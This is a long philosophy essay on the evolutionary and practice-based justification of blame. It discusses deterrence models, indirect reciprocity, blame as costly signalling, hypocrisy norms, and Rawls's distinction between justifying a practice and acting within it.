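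In this model, a population without punishers is stable, but so is a mixture of punishers and others, as long as the punishers act only when enough others will join them. Punishers have an advantage only in groups that contain exactly the number needed, because those are the only groups where each punisher makes a difference. In groups with more than enough, any one punisher could stop and lose nothing, which is also why Ana stays out when she is too sure that the other two cafés will take part. If group members are slightly related, as in foraging bands, and cooperation produces four times what cooperators give up, punishers who wait for one, two or three others can spread even when they start out rare. A minimum of four punishers in eighteen is enough to secure about two-thirds of the gains that higher minimums would bring. People who cooperate under threat but never punish do not undermine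 the arrangement, because they displace other non-punishers and leave the share of punishers about the same.

These results depend on the assumption that punishing gets much easier as more people join in. This is plausible for a fight, since a cheat who faces four people is unlikely to hit back. It is less clear for a week of coldness, although Ruth would certainly find it easier to be cold if others were too.

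### Refusing help to a cheat

A further difficulty is that most everyday sanctions involve withholding something, which can damage the reputation of whoever withholds it. People often help those with a good reputation, even when they won't meet them again, which theorists call indirect reciprocity. Under the simplest rule, helping earns a good name and refusing to help earns a bad one, whoever the other person is. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* describes this rule as unstable, because errors and habitual cheats undermine it. Anyone who refuses to help a cheat also loses their own good name. If Ruth stops doing Daniel favours, colleagues who see only the refusal will think her unkind.

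Iwasa and Ohtsuki (2005) describe eight rules, known as the leading eight, that avoid this. In their analysis, a person's reputation is either good or bad, everybody agrees on it, and the judgement of an act can depend on the reputations of both people involved. Under all eight rules, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good, so people can punish cheats without losing their own good reputation. The rules differ in how they judge a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps another bad one, and a bad person who refuses to help another bad one. Each of these three acts can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules.

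According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, cooperation under these rules becomes complete as errors become rare, and anyone who breaks the rules does worse. But this depends on public reputations. When people keep their own private records, small disagreements can spread until the population splits into camps. If Ben thinks the baker is honest, Ana's refusal to buy looks like spite to him, and he may turn against her. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, note that theorists still don't agree on how to assess people who refuse to help those with bad reputations. They propose leaving the refusers' reputations unchanged, which would at least keep them from losing a good reputation for punishing others.

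These rules capture one familiar part of desert, which is that what someone did can make it acceptable to treat them in a way that would wrong an innocent person. A bad person can also regain a good name by helping a good person, which resembles making amends.

### Anger and backing

The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model punish because they benefit from it. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus argued that such calculation could never have made large-scale cooperation possible. He was opposing followers of Thomas Hobbes, who hoped to derive political morality from self-interest and would set up enforcers to stop people from cheating. But enforcers can take bribes or leave the work to colleagues, so enforcement raises the same problem of cooperation. Loyalty to kin solves it within families but also leads to blood feuds. Gaus concluded that large groups need "rule-following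 punishers", who have internalized the group's rules and enforce them even when doing so leaves them worse off. On the account that Quigley borrows from Gaus, these punishers' anger helped their groups outlast others.

In the café example, suppose anger makes boycotting worth an extra 0.4 to Ana, whatever Ben does. Joining is now worthwhile for her if 3p + 0.4 exceeds 1, so she needs only a 1/5 chance that Ben will join, down from 1/3. If her anger is worth more than 1, she will boycott even alone. If Ben knows this, he will join too, even if he isn't angry himself. Anger may also show other people what sort of person Ana is, but here it helps by making her predictable, which it could not do if it faded whenever she worked out that a boycott wasn't worthwhile.

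Gaus's description of people who punish regardless of what they lose by it seems too simple. Boyd and colleagues cite ethnographic studies in which people gossip about an offence first, and punish only if they expect it to work and most of the group thinks it legitimate. In their model, punishers willing to act alone cannot spread unless one person's punishing produces enough cooperation to make up for everything that person loses by it. Gaus could accept this evidence and say that people get angry at an offence without calculating, but often calculate before acting on their anger.

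Fischborn (2023), in *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks judging someone responsible involves both a demand, the urge to respond to what they did, and a permission, the sense that it is all right to do so. He hypothesizes that the permission began as a check on whether others would support the punishment. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, he traces this check to early humans who hunted in pairs about 400,000 years ago. A stranger might try to take the meat after a kill. Driving him off alone was dangerous, so each hunter gained from knowing that the other was equally ready to fight.

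In the larger groups that formed from about 150,000 years ago, people could do this checking through gossip. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull recorded how an Mbuti hunter named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others' during a joint hunt in central Africa. The group walked back to camp in a bad mood, until a man called Kenge declared that they should treat Cephu as an animal. Others then joined in and listed his faults, including his deceitfulness and the dirt in his camp. Threatened with expulsion, Cephu apologised and gave up the meat. Much like the traders' announcement about the baker, Kenge's outburst let people who were already angry find out that the others were too.

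Fischborn offers his account as an alternative to the philosopher Matteo Mameli's 2013 account. On Mameli's view, to think an act wrong is partly to be disposed to anger at people who are not angry about it. This second-order anger makes punishment seem deserved, and it evolved to stop people from leaving punishment to others. Fischborn objects that there is little evidence for this. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed group punishment in fifty hunter-gatherer societies and found many people who took no part, but no mention of anyone punishing them for it. For instance, a wrongdoer's relatives may stand aside. Mameli replies that the group still expects everyone to disapprove, and that anyone who doesn't will lose reputation, but Fischborn says Mameli gives no evidence for this.

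Fischborn also objects that a claim that Cephu deserved his shaming is about Cephu, not about some bystander who failed to mind. This seems right, but it creates a difficulty for Fischborn's own account too, because whether the camp would support Kenge is also a fact about other people. Kenge could, moreover, have expected everyone's support against a man he knew to be innocent. Fischborn can answer that he is explaining where the judgement came from, not what it means now. He admits that his account is speculative and does not explain why people came to care about a wrongdoer's intentions.

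### Blame when coordination fails

In *Go fishing! Responsibility judgments when cooperation breaks down*, Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues ran two experiments on how people assign blame within a group that has failed to coordinate. They told participants about three fishermen who live far apart and cannot confer. Between one and three fallen trees block the road to their village. Each man can either fish or clear trees that day, and his strength, from one to three, is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can move. The men share the income equally, but earn nothing if the road stays blocked.

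In the first experiment, fifty participants judged what one of the men should do in various situations. In one, three trees blocked the road and the men had strengths of three, two and one. The strongest could clear the road alone while the others fished, or the other two could clear it while he fished. Both plans would bring in three sacks of fish. Participants favoured the first plan by 82 per cent, presumably because it needs less coordination. Their answers fitted a model in which each man works out what the others will probably do, taking into account that they are doing the same.

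In the second experiment, sixty participants saw what all three men had done and rated how much each was to blame for the group missing its best result. They blamed a man more the further he had departed from the choice the model predicted, and the more pivotal his act was. A man was fully pivotal if the group would have achieved its best result had he alone acted differently, and half as pivotal if one other man would also have had to change. A score that gave a weight of 0.6 to the unexpectedness of the choice and 0.4 to how pivotal it was correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings, compared with 0.85 for unexpectedness alone and 0.82 for pivotality alone.

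Allen and colleagues chose the weights to fit these same answers, which partly explains the match. Participants may also have taken the question to be about who made the mistake, not who deserved resentment, since none of the fishermen meant any harm. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that blame concerns what people can count on from one another. Participants could blame a man who spent the day moving trees if he should have realised that someone stronger would be there.

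### The scapegoat problem

The fishermen differed only in their strength and their choices, so participants had little else to go on. In other cases, people can agree on a target for reasons unrelated to conduct. Scott Alexander gives an example on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Ten starving castaways in a lifeboat agree to draw lots to decide whom to eat. Just before the draw, Albert shouts that they should all eat Bob. This cuts everyone else's risk of being eaten from one in ten to zero, so they do it. The next time, everybody shouts a different name at once, so they agree on no one. A day later, eight of the nine shout the name of Charlotte, the only blonde. Nobody in the boat has anything against blondes, but her hair makes her the easiest person to agree on, just as Grand Central Station was the easiest place for Schelling's students to agree on.

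A shared judgement of blame can pick out a victim in the same way. In the café example, the traders' announcement makes Ana more confident of Ben whether or not the baker sold any stale bread. Hoffman's *Blame games* illustrates this with the biblical story of Naboth, who refused to sell King Ahab his vineyard. Queen Jezebel had two men swear falsely that Naboth had blasphemed against God and the king. The people of his city stoned him, and Ahab took the vineyard. Hoffman adds that when groups look for someone to expel, it is safest to reveal as little as possible, because the first person to stand out becomes the target.

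A theory by the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban partly explains why people are usually blamed for their acts and not for traits such as their hair. On this theory, bystanders to a quarrel do best if they all take the same side, because evenly matched camps fight longest and do each other the most harm. If bystanders always backed the stronger party, they would create tyrants, and if they always backed their friends, they would often divide into equal camps. By judging what the disputants did, they can all choose the same side without always favouring the same person. But any publicly known rule about acts would serve this purpose, even a rule against something harmless, such as praying in the wrong words. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason against blaming people for their hair than against blaming harmless heretics.

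### How much of desert deterrence recovers

A practice cannot deter wrongdoing if its targets are chosen arbitrarily. The seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model saves 6 by cheating, and with the numbers used above a joint boycott costs him 7.2. If buyers boycotted him as often after honest deliveries as after dishonest ones, he would have no reason to be honest. Deterring him requires that the chance of a boycott after cheating exceed the chance after honest dealing by more than 6/7.2, or 5/6. Even if buyers boycott him every time he cheats, they must boycott him after fewer than one in six honest deliveries.

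Punishers also need a reason to accept any losses from punishing. The castaways gain directly from killing Charlotte, but the café owners lose by boycotting the baker and recover their loss only if the baker improves. They would gain nothing by hurting a baker at random. Scapegoating should therefore be most common where the victim has something others want, such as a vineyard, or where people fear they will be the next target if they don't join in.

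Deterrence gives a community a reason to blame people for what they have done, under rules they could have known and followed. This is a large part of practice-based desert, and it explains why Ruth's friends should be cold to Daniel and not to whichever colleague is least popular. But deterrence depends on what people believe, so punishing a baker whom everyone wrongly thinks guilty deters others just as effectively as punishing a guilty one. Critics of instrumentalism object that it would therefore justify punishing the innocent whenever that was useful.

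The sanction view also has trouble explaining how much blame someone deserves. If a seller saves 6 by cheating and buyers detect only half of his cheating, a boycott must cost him more than 12 to outweigh the saving. But being good at hiding his cheating does not seem to make him deserve twice as much blame.

Successful deterrence does not show that the rules are fair. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if a boycott needs only members of an elite to be effective, their model allows a standard that ignores wrongs done to peasants. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue that punishment can sustain a behavior whether or not it benefits the group.

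Excuses are perhaps the largest gap. In Boyd and colleagues' model, people who intend to cooperate sometimes fail to, either by mistake or because cooperating would be too great a burden, and punishers treat them like cheats. Deterrence gives punishers a reason to excuse what nobody could have avoided, since no penalty will prevent it, but also a reason to reject excuses that are easy to fake. Suppose Daniel really sent Ruth's news to the wrong person by accident. A circle of friends that punished every leak alike might keep its secrets better, because everyone would check the address before pressing send. Ruth could see the advantage of such a rule and still think Daniel did not deserve her anger.

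## Blame as a signal

Deterrence depends on how blame affects the wrongdoer, but bystanders also learn something about the blamer. Suppose Daniel reveals Ruth's secret, and Mina, a colleague who hardly knows Ruth, tells him in front of the whole office that he behaved badly. The others may conclude that Mina would keep their secrets. Some philosophers think such effects help explain why people blame, and a few think they explain what blame is.

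Mina cannot show that she is discreet just by saying so, because gossips have as much reason to say it as anyone else. A costly signal is an act that reveals a trait because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the trait.

### Two strangers and a promise

Kogelmann and Wallace, in *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* (2018), describe two strangers, Althea and Bertha, who belong to the same large society. Each wants to show the other good will, but only if the other will do the same. They are in an assurance game, like the stag hunters, with these payoffs:

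| | Bertha shows good will | Bertha shows ill will |
|---|---|---|
| Althea shows good will | 10 each | Althea 0, Bertha 3 |
| Althea shows ill will | Althea 3, Bertha 0 | 2 each |

Althea's promise of good will proves no more than a hunter's promise did, since she gains by being believed whether or not she means it. Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it doesn't change anyone's payoffs.

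Now suppose Althea cuts her hand as she makes the promise, and the pain lowers her payoff by 0.5. If she plans ill will and the cut wins Bertha over, she gets 2.5, more than the 2 she would get if they both showed ill will. So an insincere Althea might cut herself too. But if the pain lowers her payoff by more than 1, an insincere Althea gets less than the 2 she could have guaranteed by showing ill will without the cut, even if the trick works. A sincere Althea who wins Bertha over gets 10 minus the loss from the pain, which is still more than 2 if that loss is less than 8. Bertha can therefore trust a signal that lowers Althea's payoff by more than 1 but less than 8.

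Kogelmann and Wallace say that the slightest doubt about Bertha can push Althea into ill will, but this doesn't follow from their payoffs. If p is the chance that Bertha shows good will, good will is worth 10p to Althea and ill will is worth 2 + p, so good will is the better choice whenever p exceeds 2/9. Althea could think ill will three times as likely as good will and still do best by showing good will, so she hardly needs assurance. This is easy to fix by making exploitation worth −10 instead of 0. Good will would then be the better choice only when p exceeded 12/19, or about 0.63, and a signal that lowered the sender's payoff by between 1 and 8 would still separate the sincere from the insincere.

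A more serious difficulty is that everyone in the model likes mutual good will best. Suppose Bertha may instead be dealing with a swindler, who gets 12 from exploiting her and otherwise has Althea's payoffs. Winning Bertha's trust raises the swindler's payoff from 2 to 12, a gain of 10, while a sincere person gains only 8. If sending a signal lowers both their payoffs equally, the swindler will therefore send it whenever a sincere person would. To screen out swindlers, a signal has to lower their payoff more than it lowers an honest person's.

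### Blaming against the crowd

Kogelmann and Wallace think that blame can win a stranger's trust. When Mina blames Daniel, she tells him that he acted with ill will and signals to everyone listening that she cares how people treat Ruth. Most blame of this sort carries little risk, however. If everybody in the office already disapproves of Daniel, Mina loses nothing by joining in, and a gossip who didn't care about Ruth could say the same words.

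Blaming someone becomes risky when other people disagree. In Kogelmann and Wallace's main example, Dupree lives in a community that kills women who break its sexual rules. After the community kills Cassidy, a young woman he doesn't know, he tells his neighbours that what they did was disgusting. They may shun him, call him a moral monster or refuse to serve him in their shops. On Kogelmann and Wallace's view, because he could have avoided all this by keeping quiet, his neighbours should conclude that he acts from good will if they can find no selfish motive. Kogelmann and Wallace admit that the inference is weaker when a speaker stands to gain, as when a white man complains about affirmative action in hiring.

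There is some tension in this example. Dupree's outburst hurts his standing with his neighbours because they take it as an attack on them. If they came to see it as a sign of good will, they would have less reason to shun him, and he would give up less by sending the signal. The signal seems to work better on people he isn't blaming. A young woman in the community who had kept her doubts to herself, for example, would find it useful to learn that Dupree would speak up for a stranger.

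Kogelmann and Wallace add several conditions for blame to be informative. People may disagree about what deserves blame, but they need to recognise one another's ways of expressing it. When Esau shows a wrongdoer the sole of his shoe, which expresses indignation in many Arab cultures, the Western victim he means to support is puzzled. People must also believe that moral argument has some point, or they will say nothing. And they must take their critics seriously. Guyute blames a Trump voter but finds the voter's angry reply hilarious, so he suffers none of the discomfort that would have made his blame informative. He may still suffer in other ways, for example if his neighbours stop doing business with him.

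The argument is about strangers, because Kogelmann and Wallace think that friends and relatives usually want to show good will unconditionally. They claim that blaming across moral disagreement is one way to provide assurance, not that blame exists for this purpose or consists in signalling.

### Moral torch fishing

Shoemaker and Vargas (2019) make the stronger claim in *Moral torch fishing*. The title refers to a custom on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll, where some men fish by torchlight at night as well as by day. They sleep very little and catch far fewer fish at night than in daylight, but the custom lets them show their stamina and skill, which can bring them higher status and better marriages.

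Shoemaker and Vargas think that blame is a costly response to someone breaking a norm, and that its function is to signal the blamer's commitment to a set of norms and to enforcing them. They offer this as an alternative to theories that identify blame with a particular mental state, such as a belief or an emotion. Those theories have trouble accounting for both furious and calm blame. On the signalling theory, any state that serves the function counts as blame. The theory also covers norms outside morality, so a footballer who blames a teammate for a careless pass is doing the same kind of thing as Mina.

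Testa's doctoral thesis, *The Nature of Blame*, gives the fullest defence of this theory after Shoemaker and Vargas's own. He thinks that blamers show competence as well as commitment, because they have noticed that something went wrong and grasped why it matters. Blame can be unpleasant to feel, and it may damage a friendship or anger an employer. Before they can blame, people also have to learn many subtle, changing rules and come to care about them. In return, blamers gain a place in the moral community and a reputation that makes others willing to cooperate with them.

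Testa argues that blame is hard to fake because a pretender has to get the face, voice and gestures right, and faces serious consequences if caught. He asks how you would react if you discovered that your spouse had only ever pretended to disapprove of adultery. This partly answers the problem of the swindler, since someone who really cares about a norm gets angry without trying, while a swindler has to perform and risk exposure. But some people are good actors, and many express blame in writing, where readers can't see their face or hear their voice.

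Vargas made the idea part of constitutive instrumentalism, his account of why cooperative creatures need responsibility practices. His main justification for the practices is the kind of agency they build, but he thinks they work partly through costly signals about who is fit to cooperate with. In his 2021 paper he argues that certain conditions disrupt the practices, which then lose their usual authority over us. He does not think these conditions are common enough to justify giving up the practices. If signalling matters as much as he says, the practices should run into trouble wherever blame stops revealing anything, for example where blaming takes no effort or risk, or where people cannot read one another's reactions. Mina's colleagues would learn much less from her blame if the office manager had ordered everyone to denounce Daniel.

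In a 2016 paper in *Nature*, the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether punishment can signal trustworthiness. Their model assumes that people who have more to gain from being trustworthy also find it less of a burden to punish on other people's behalf. Participants could give up money to punish someone who had behaved selfishly towards a third person, and others then decided how much money to entrust to them. Punishers were entrusted with more than non-punishers, and returned more of what they received. When participants could help the victim directly, they punished less often, and punishing was a weaker sign of trustworthiness. These results support the idea that bystanders learn something from punishment, but they don't show that signalling is the function of blame. The experiments also leave out much of what resentment involves, since participants only paid to reduce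 a stranger's winnings.

### Why people condemn hypocrites

People who punish wrongdoing earn trust, so hypocrites can gain trust by condemning wrongs they commit themselves. Ruth gave away one of Daniel's secrets last year, and if her colleagues knew, many would think she had no business blaming him. Piovarchy argues in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling* that hypocrites lack the commitment their blame signals, and that letting hypocritical blame pass threatens a system everyone relies on.

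Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025), model this idea as a game. A vegan organisation has a comfortable job to fill and wants to give it to a committed vegan. Applicants know whether they are vegans, but the employer doesn't. Getting the job is worth 1 to any applicant, and not getting it is worth 0. The employer gets 1 from hiring a vegan, 0 from hiring a meat-eater, and a value in between from leaving the post empty.

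If applicants lose nothing by lying, everyone who wants the job claims to be a vegan, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Suppose that 60 per cent of applicants are vegans and that an empty post is worth 0.7 to the employer. Hiring someone at random is worth only 0.6, so the employer hires nobody, not even the real vegans.

Now suppose that people despise anyone who preaches veganism and eats meat, and that an applicant who lies expects to lose c from their contempt. If c is more than 1, the job isn't worth lying for. Meat-eaters admit what they eat, and the employer can hire anyone who claims to be a vegan. On average this is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 to the employer, up from 0.7. If c is less than 1, meat-eaters go on lying. The size of c depends on how often liars get caught. If people catch one hypocrite in four, their contempt has to hurt more than four times as much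 as the job is worth to deter lying.

Unlike the knife wound, this penalty falls almost entirely on the insincere, because a real vegan has no double life to discover. It could therefore deter even the swindler. Jeffers and Schaefer don't expect a society to eliminate hypocrisy, because some people care little about their reputation and will lie regardless, and because condemning hypocrites burdens those who do it.

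The model explains two odd features of how people judge hypocrites. Expressing good values normally counts in a person's favour, but an employer who condemns racism and then refuses to hire black applicants seems worse for having condemned it. People also object to hypocrisy even when they object to neither the words nor the conduct. A smoker may see nothing wrong with smoking, or with campaigning against it, and still despise an anti-smoking campaigner who smokes. Both reactions make sense if the purpose of blaming hypocrites is to keep moral claims informative. Hypocrites who admit that they sometimes break their own rule mislead no one, and in a 2017 study that Jeffers and Schaefer cite, Jordan and colleagues found that people judged them much more gently. Participants thought them no worse than people who broke the rule without ever having endorsed it.

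R. Jay Wallace (not the Wallace of the assurance model) explains hypocrisy differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), he thinks hypocrites treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than that of the people they blame, which violates equality. Jeffers and Schaefer reply that hypocrites who apologise usually do so for breaking the rule, and not to the people they criticised. They add that even societies that care little for equality condemn hypocrisy. The two explanations seem compatible, since Daniel can resent Ruth's double standard while her colleagues resent having misjudged her.

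The signalling explanation fits less well when hypocrites are political opponents. Conservative commentators have attacked Al Gore for living in luxury while campaigning on the climate, but few of them were thinking of cooperating with him. Jeffers and Schaefer suggest that political rivals exploit a norm that exists to protect trust. That is believable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because they say the theory could hold even if people mostly accuse outsiders of hypocrisy.

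### Blame that nobody sees

If blame is a signal, it is hard to see what silent resentment or blame directed at the dead would signal. Kogelmann and Wallace avoid the problem because they consider only expressed blame. Shoemaker and Vargas face it because they define blame by its signaling function.

Shoemaker and Vargas could answer that a thing can have a function without always performing it. A smoke alarm is still an alarm in an empty house. Hidden anger also tends to show, as Testa's point about involuntary signals suggests, so Ruth's friends may notice that she goes quiet when Daniel comes in. But the smoke alarm counts as an alarm because it is built like other alarms. If Ruth's silent resentment counts as blame because it is the same emotion that other people express, then the emotion seems to make it blame, rather than the function, as Shoemaker and Vargas proposed.

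Fricker's *What's the Point of Blame* treats open accusation as the basic kind of blame and compares silent blame to a warning that someone decides not to give. The comparison is not quite right, because a person who withholds a warning has not warned anyone, whereas Ruth does blame Daniel, though silently.

The definition may also include too much. Suppose Ruth's sister sends her four-year-old to his room for blurting out a secret, and puts up with an hour of screaming. She has made a costly response to a broken norm and shown that she means to enforce it. But she may not blame him, since she knows he is too young to keep secrets. Signalling could still be one of blame's characteristic functions. *How Blame Functions* (Wang 2022) defines blame by a cluster of functions that includes signalling, protest and communication. Wang points out that these can conflict. If Ruth shouts at Daniel in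 front of the office, she makes her commitment obvious to everyone, but he is less likely to listen than if she had spoken to him alone.

### Display and accuracy

A signalling theory explains Ruth's blame partly by what she could gain from an audience, which looks like the wrong sort of reason to be angry with anyone. A defender can give the answer Binmore gave about his songbirds, and can add that signalling gives people a reason not to calculate these gains, because bystanders learn less from anger faked to impress them.

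Some people feign blame. *Virtue Signaling and Moral Discourse*, by Flowerree and Satta, describes a dispute about people who use moral language to make themselves look good. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, who call this moral grandstanding, think it corrodes moral discussion, while Neil Levy and Evan Westra think it is sometimes beneficial. Kogelmann and Wallace suggest that grandstanding may help assure others if it takes enough time and effort, even if it is morally suspect.

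Their own model gives a reason to doubt that joining a popular attack achieves much, since it takes little effort or risk to blame someone whom everyone else is blaming. But they also think that someone who shows no indignation when a stranger is wronged reveals a lack of good will. If the whole office is condemning Daniel, Mina may therefore join in only because silence would look bad, and her colleagues learn only that she noticed what was expected of her.

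The signalling account explains excuses better than the deterrence account does. If Ruth stays furious with Daniel over a leak that her friends know was an accident, she shows them that an honest mistake could end their friendship with her. If she wants them to trust her, she has reason to accept Daniel's excuse.

This works only if her friends know about the accident. If they don't, her fury looks like loyalty to a good rule, and a false accusation can make an accuser look as principled as a true one. Communities have some protection against this. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, they set standards of evidence for blame and expect people to back up their accusations, partly because blame can harm everyone involved. An accuser who expects questions has a reason to get the facts right. That pressure is probably weakest when the accused is already unpopular, because few people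 will ask for evidence, and anyone who does may seem to be siding with the wrongdoer.

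## Desert within a practice

Deterrence and signalling both explain blame by its effects, whereas Ruth thinks Daniel deserves her anger because of what he did. If people keep up the practice for its effects, it may seem that nobody really deserves anything under its rules, and that talk of desert is just a useful way to keep people in line. Defenders of the practice-based view reply that people can keep a practice for its future effects even if, within it, they respond only to what someone has done.

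### Blame as a means of influence

Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart saw no need for this reply. Schlick thought the point of blame and punishment was to change people's motives, so the person responsible for an act is the one whose motives must change to prevent more acts like it. Smart compared a lazy boy with a stupid one. Blaming the lazy boy for bad schoolwork may make him try harder, but blaming the stupid boy does no good. According to Jefferson, Smart concluded that a responsible agent is simply someone whom praise and blame can influence.

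Quigley points out that Schlick was describing what people already do when they blame, while Smart was recommending that they blame for the sake of good results, whether or not they already do. Schlick's description is hard to believe. When a French court convicted the Gestapo officer Klaus Barbie in 1987, more than forty years after his crimes, few of the people indignant with him can have hoped to improve his behaviour.

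Smart's recommendation has odd consequences. The philosopher C. A. Campbell objected that punishing a dog for stealing its master's lunch may well improve its conduct, though nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible. A toddler who draws on the wallpaper might respond better to a show of fury than a spiteful houseguest who did the same, which would give Smart more reason to show fury at the toddler. And if a wrongdoer would behave better once people resented his children too, Smart would have a reason to resent the children.

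In 1947 the British philosopher E. F. Carritt gave the best-known version of the charge that utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much happiness they produce, can justify punishing the innocent. He imagined that a very cruel kind of crime had become common and nobody could catch the criminals. Hanging an innocent man whom everyone believed to be guilty might deter them. Carritt thought that a utilitarian would have to approve.

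### Rawls on judges and legislators

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, answers Carritt by separating questions within a practice, which concern whether a response fits the rules, from questions about the practice, which concern whether the rules are worth having. In his example, a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father says that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy had asked why people put one another in jail at all, the father might have said that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge answers the first kind of question by looking back at what J did, while a legislator answers the second by looking ahead to what the law will achieve.

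Rawls uses "practice" for an activity that a system of rules defines. A person can swing a piece of wood anywhere but can strike out only in a game of baseball. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because he thought it would be best on this occasion, people would take it as a joke. After the game he could argue that four strikes would make baseball better, but he would be proposing a change to the rules.

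Promising is also a practice in this sense. Rawls thinks that if someone's only explanation for breaking a promise were that it was best on the whole, we would wonder whether he knew what a promise was. Promises let others plan around what the promisor will do, and this works only if the promisor gives up the right to reconsider the matter on its merits. There are therefore good utilitarian reasons for a practice in which "it was best on the whole" is no excuse, though avoiding a disaster may still be one.

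Rawls applies this even to promises that nobody else knows about, such as a son's promise to his dying father. Breaking it could not weaken public trust in promises. But if the practice made an exception for such cases, dying people could no longer obtain a kind of promise that they often want. The same reasoning covers secrets confided shortly before death.

Other rules only summarize past decisions. Someone who has often had to decide whether to tell dying people what is wrong with them may adopt a rule to save time, and may set it aside whenever a case seems unusual. Rawls thinks philosophers have misunderstood utilitarianism because they treat the rules of punishment and promising this way.

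To answer Carritt, Rawls imagines an institution called "telishment", whose officials may frame an innocent man during a wave of crime if they believe this is best for society. Nobody could easily check their decisions, and people would not know whether a convict had been punished or telished, or whether they would be next. Penalties also work somewhat like prices, which cannot guide buyers if they change at random or are revealed only after the sale. So even if framing one man seemed useful, a utilitarian would have little reason to set up an institution that allowed it.

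This is a good argument against secret injustice, but it is weaker against open injustice. In the village that punishes a thief's brother, nobody deceives anyone, and every thief knows the penalty in advance. Rawls could say that this isn't punishment, which he defines as falling on people for breaking a rule, but the villagers could call it something else. Rawls notes that utilitarians could add individual rights that limit what a society may do for the general benefit, but he chooses not to rely on them. A defender of practice-based desert probably needs some such limit.

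Informal blame also differs from law because it has no separate officials. Ruth judges Daniel, and she could also help change her circle's customs. She can still tell the two roles apart. She acts as a judge when she asks whether Daniel leaked her news by accident, and as a legislator when she wonders whether her friends are too hard on gossips. The comparison with baseball is also imperfect, because nobody can strike out without baseball, whereas Daniel could betray Ruth without any practice of blame. On the practice-based view, the practice is needed only for him to deserve anger for the betrayal.

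### Two levels of justification for blame

Vargas calls his instrumentalist theory the agency cultivation model. On this model, blaming people who act with ill will and excusing those who don't makes people more responsive to moral considerations over time, largely through habit. A girl may at first keep her friends' secrets only to avoid their anger, but she often comes to care about keeping them and does so even when nobody would find out if she told. The theory excludes dogs and toddlers because they can't grasp moral considerations.

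In *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification*, Vargas (2015) counts it as an advantage that his theory needs no "spooky" picture of human agency. He admits that he is revising what people ordinarily think. But as Cabantangan (2024) explains in *Playing the Game of Praise and Blame*, the revision affects only beliefs about why people should look back at what a wrongdoer did, and they still look back as they did before.

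Jacob Barrett's *Optimism About Moral Responsibility* (2020) takes up P. F. Strawson's remark that the optimist's account leaves out the reactive attitudes. Barrett argues that the practice as a whole is justified because it regulates behaviour and makes personal relationships possible. The effect on relationships gives people a reason to remain capable of resentment even when resentment improves nobody. Quigley reports that Barrett also argues, against Smart, that regulating behaviour seems to require people to generally punish violations of social rules because they are violations. If so, someone who cares only about results has reason not to blame people in the way Smart recommends.

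Quigley's own view justifies only the minimum of backward-looking blame that cooperation needs. Beyond that minimum, the sceptic's objection to hurting people for what they could not ultimately control is a good reason for reform. Since nobody knows where the minimum lies, Quigley recommends gradual experiments, such as excusing people more readily on grounds of mental illness. Quigley is not asking people to maximise anything, since a society that stopped at the minimum might be less prosperous than one that blamed a little more.

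Quigley thinks that no injustice remains once reformers have made every justified change to a practice, because offenders then get what they deserve by its standards and nobody has a good reason to alter those standards. This seems too optimistic. If a crew can survive only by leaving one sailor behind, they may be right to do it, but the sailor can still say that his fate is unfair.

Vargas's theory also faces what Cabantangan calls objections from inefficacy. If the practice's effects justify it, a different practice with better effects would have a better justification. Pereboom argues that people would do more to develop moral agency if they considered the effects of blame case by case. McGeer points out that the ordinary rules often call for blaming psychopaths, whom blame is unlikely to improve. Vargas can reply that switching would be burdensome because people need rules they can easily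 absorb, but Pereboom cites social psychology to argue that his alternative is still better.

Cabantangan proposes to avoid this dispute by treating praise and blame as a game, in the philosopher Bernard Suits's sense of the word. A game has a goal that can be described without its rules, such as reaching a line before anyone else. The rules forbid efficient ways of reaching it, such as riding a motorcycle down the track, and players accept this because they want to play. Someone who sprints down a running track to defuse a bomb beyond the finishing line isn't racing, even if she stays in her lane. In the game of praise and blame, the goal is to develop better moral agents, and the rules forbid some useful moves, such as blaming someone for an accident to show onlookers how much you value your property. Cabantangan claims only that describing blame as a game has advantages, not that people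 already see it as one. If it were described that way, the inefficiency of its rules would not be an objection to them, since games have inefficient rules by design.

The comparison with games explains how people can follow inefficient rules wholeheartedly, but it is less good at explaining why they may impose those rules on others. Runners who lose a race have no complaint because they chose to run, but Daniel never agreed to take part. If gentler rules would do as much good, citing the existing rules is a poor answer to someone you are hurting.

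### Whether the two levels collapse into one

If results are what matter, it seems Ruth should ignore the rules whenever that would do more good. The two-level view would then be no different from Smart's.

Part of the reply is that people are bad at predicting the effects of blame. Suppose a circle of friends deals with a hundred deliberate leaks. Blame does 1 unit of good in ninety cases and 2 units of harm in the other ten. If the friends blame everyone who leaks, the net good is 90 − 20 = 70. If they judge each case by its likely effects and are right with probability a, they blame in 90a of the good cases and 10(1 − a) of the bad ones, so the net good is 90a − 20(1 − a) = 110a − 20. This is more than 70 only if a is above about 0.82, and angry people probably can't predict the effects of their anger that accurately.

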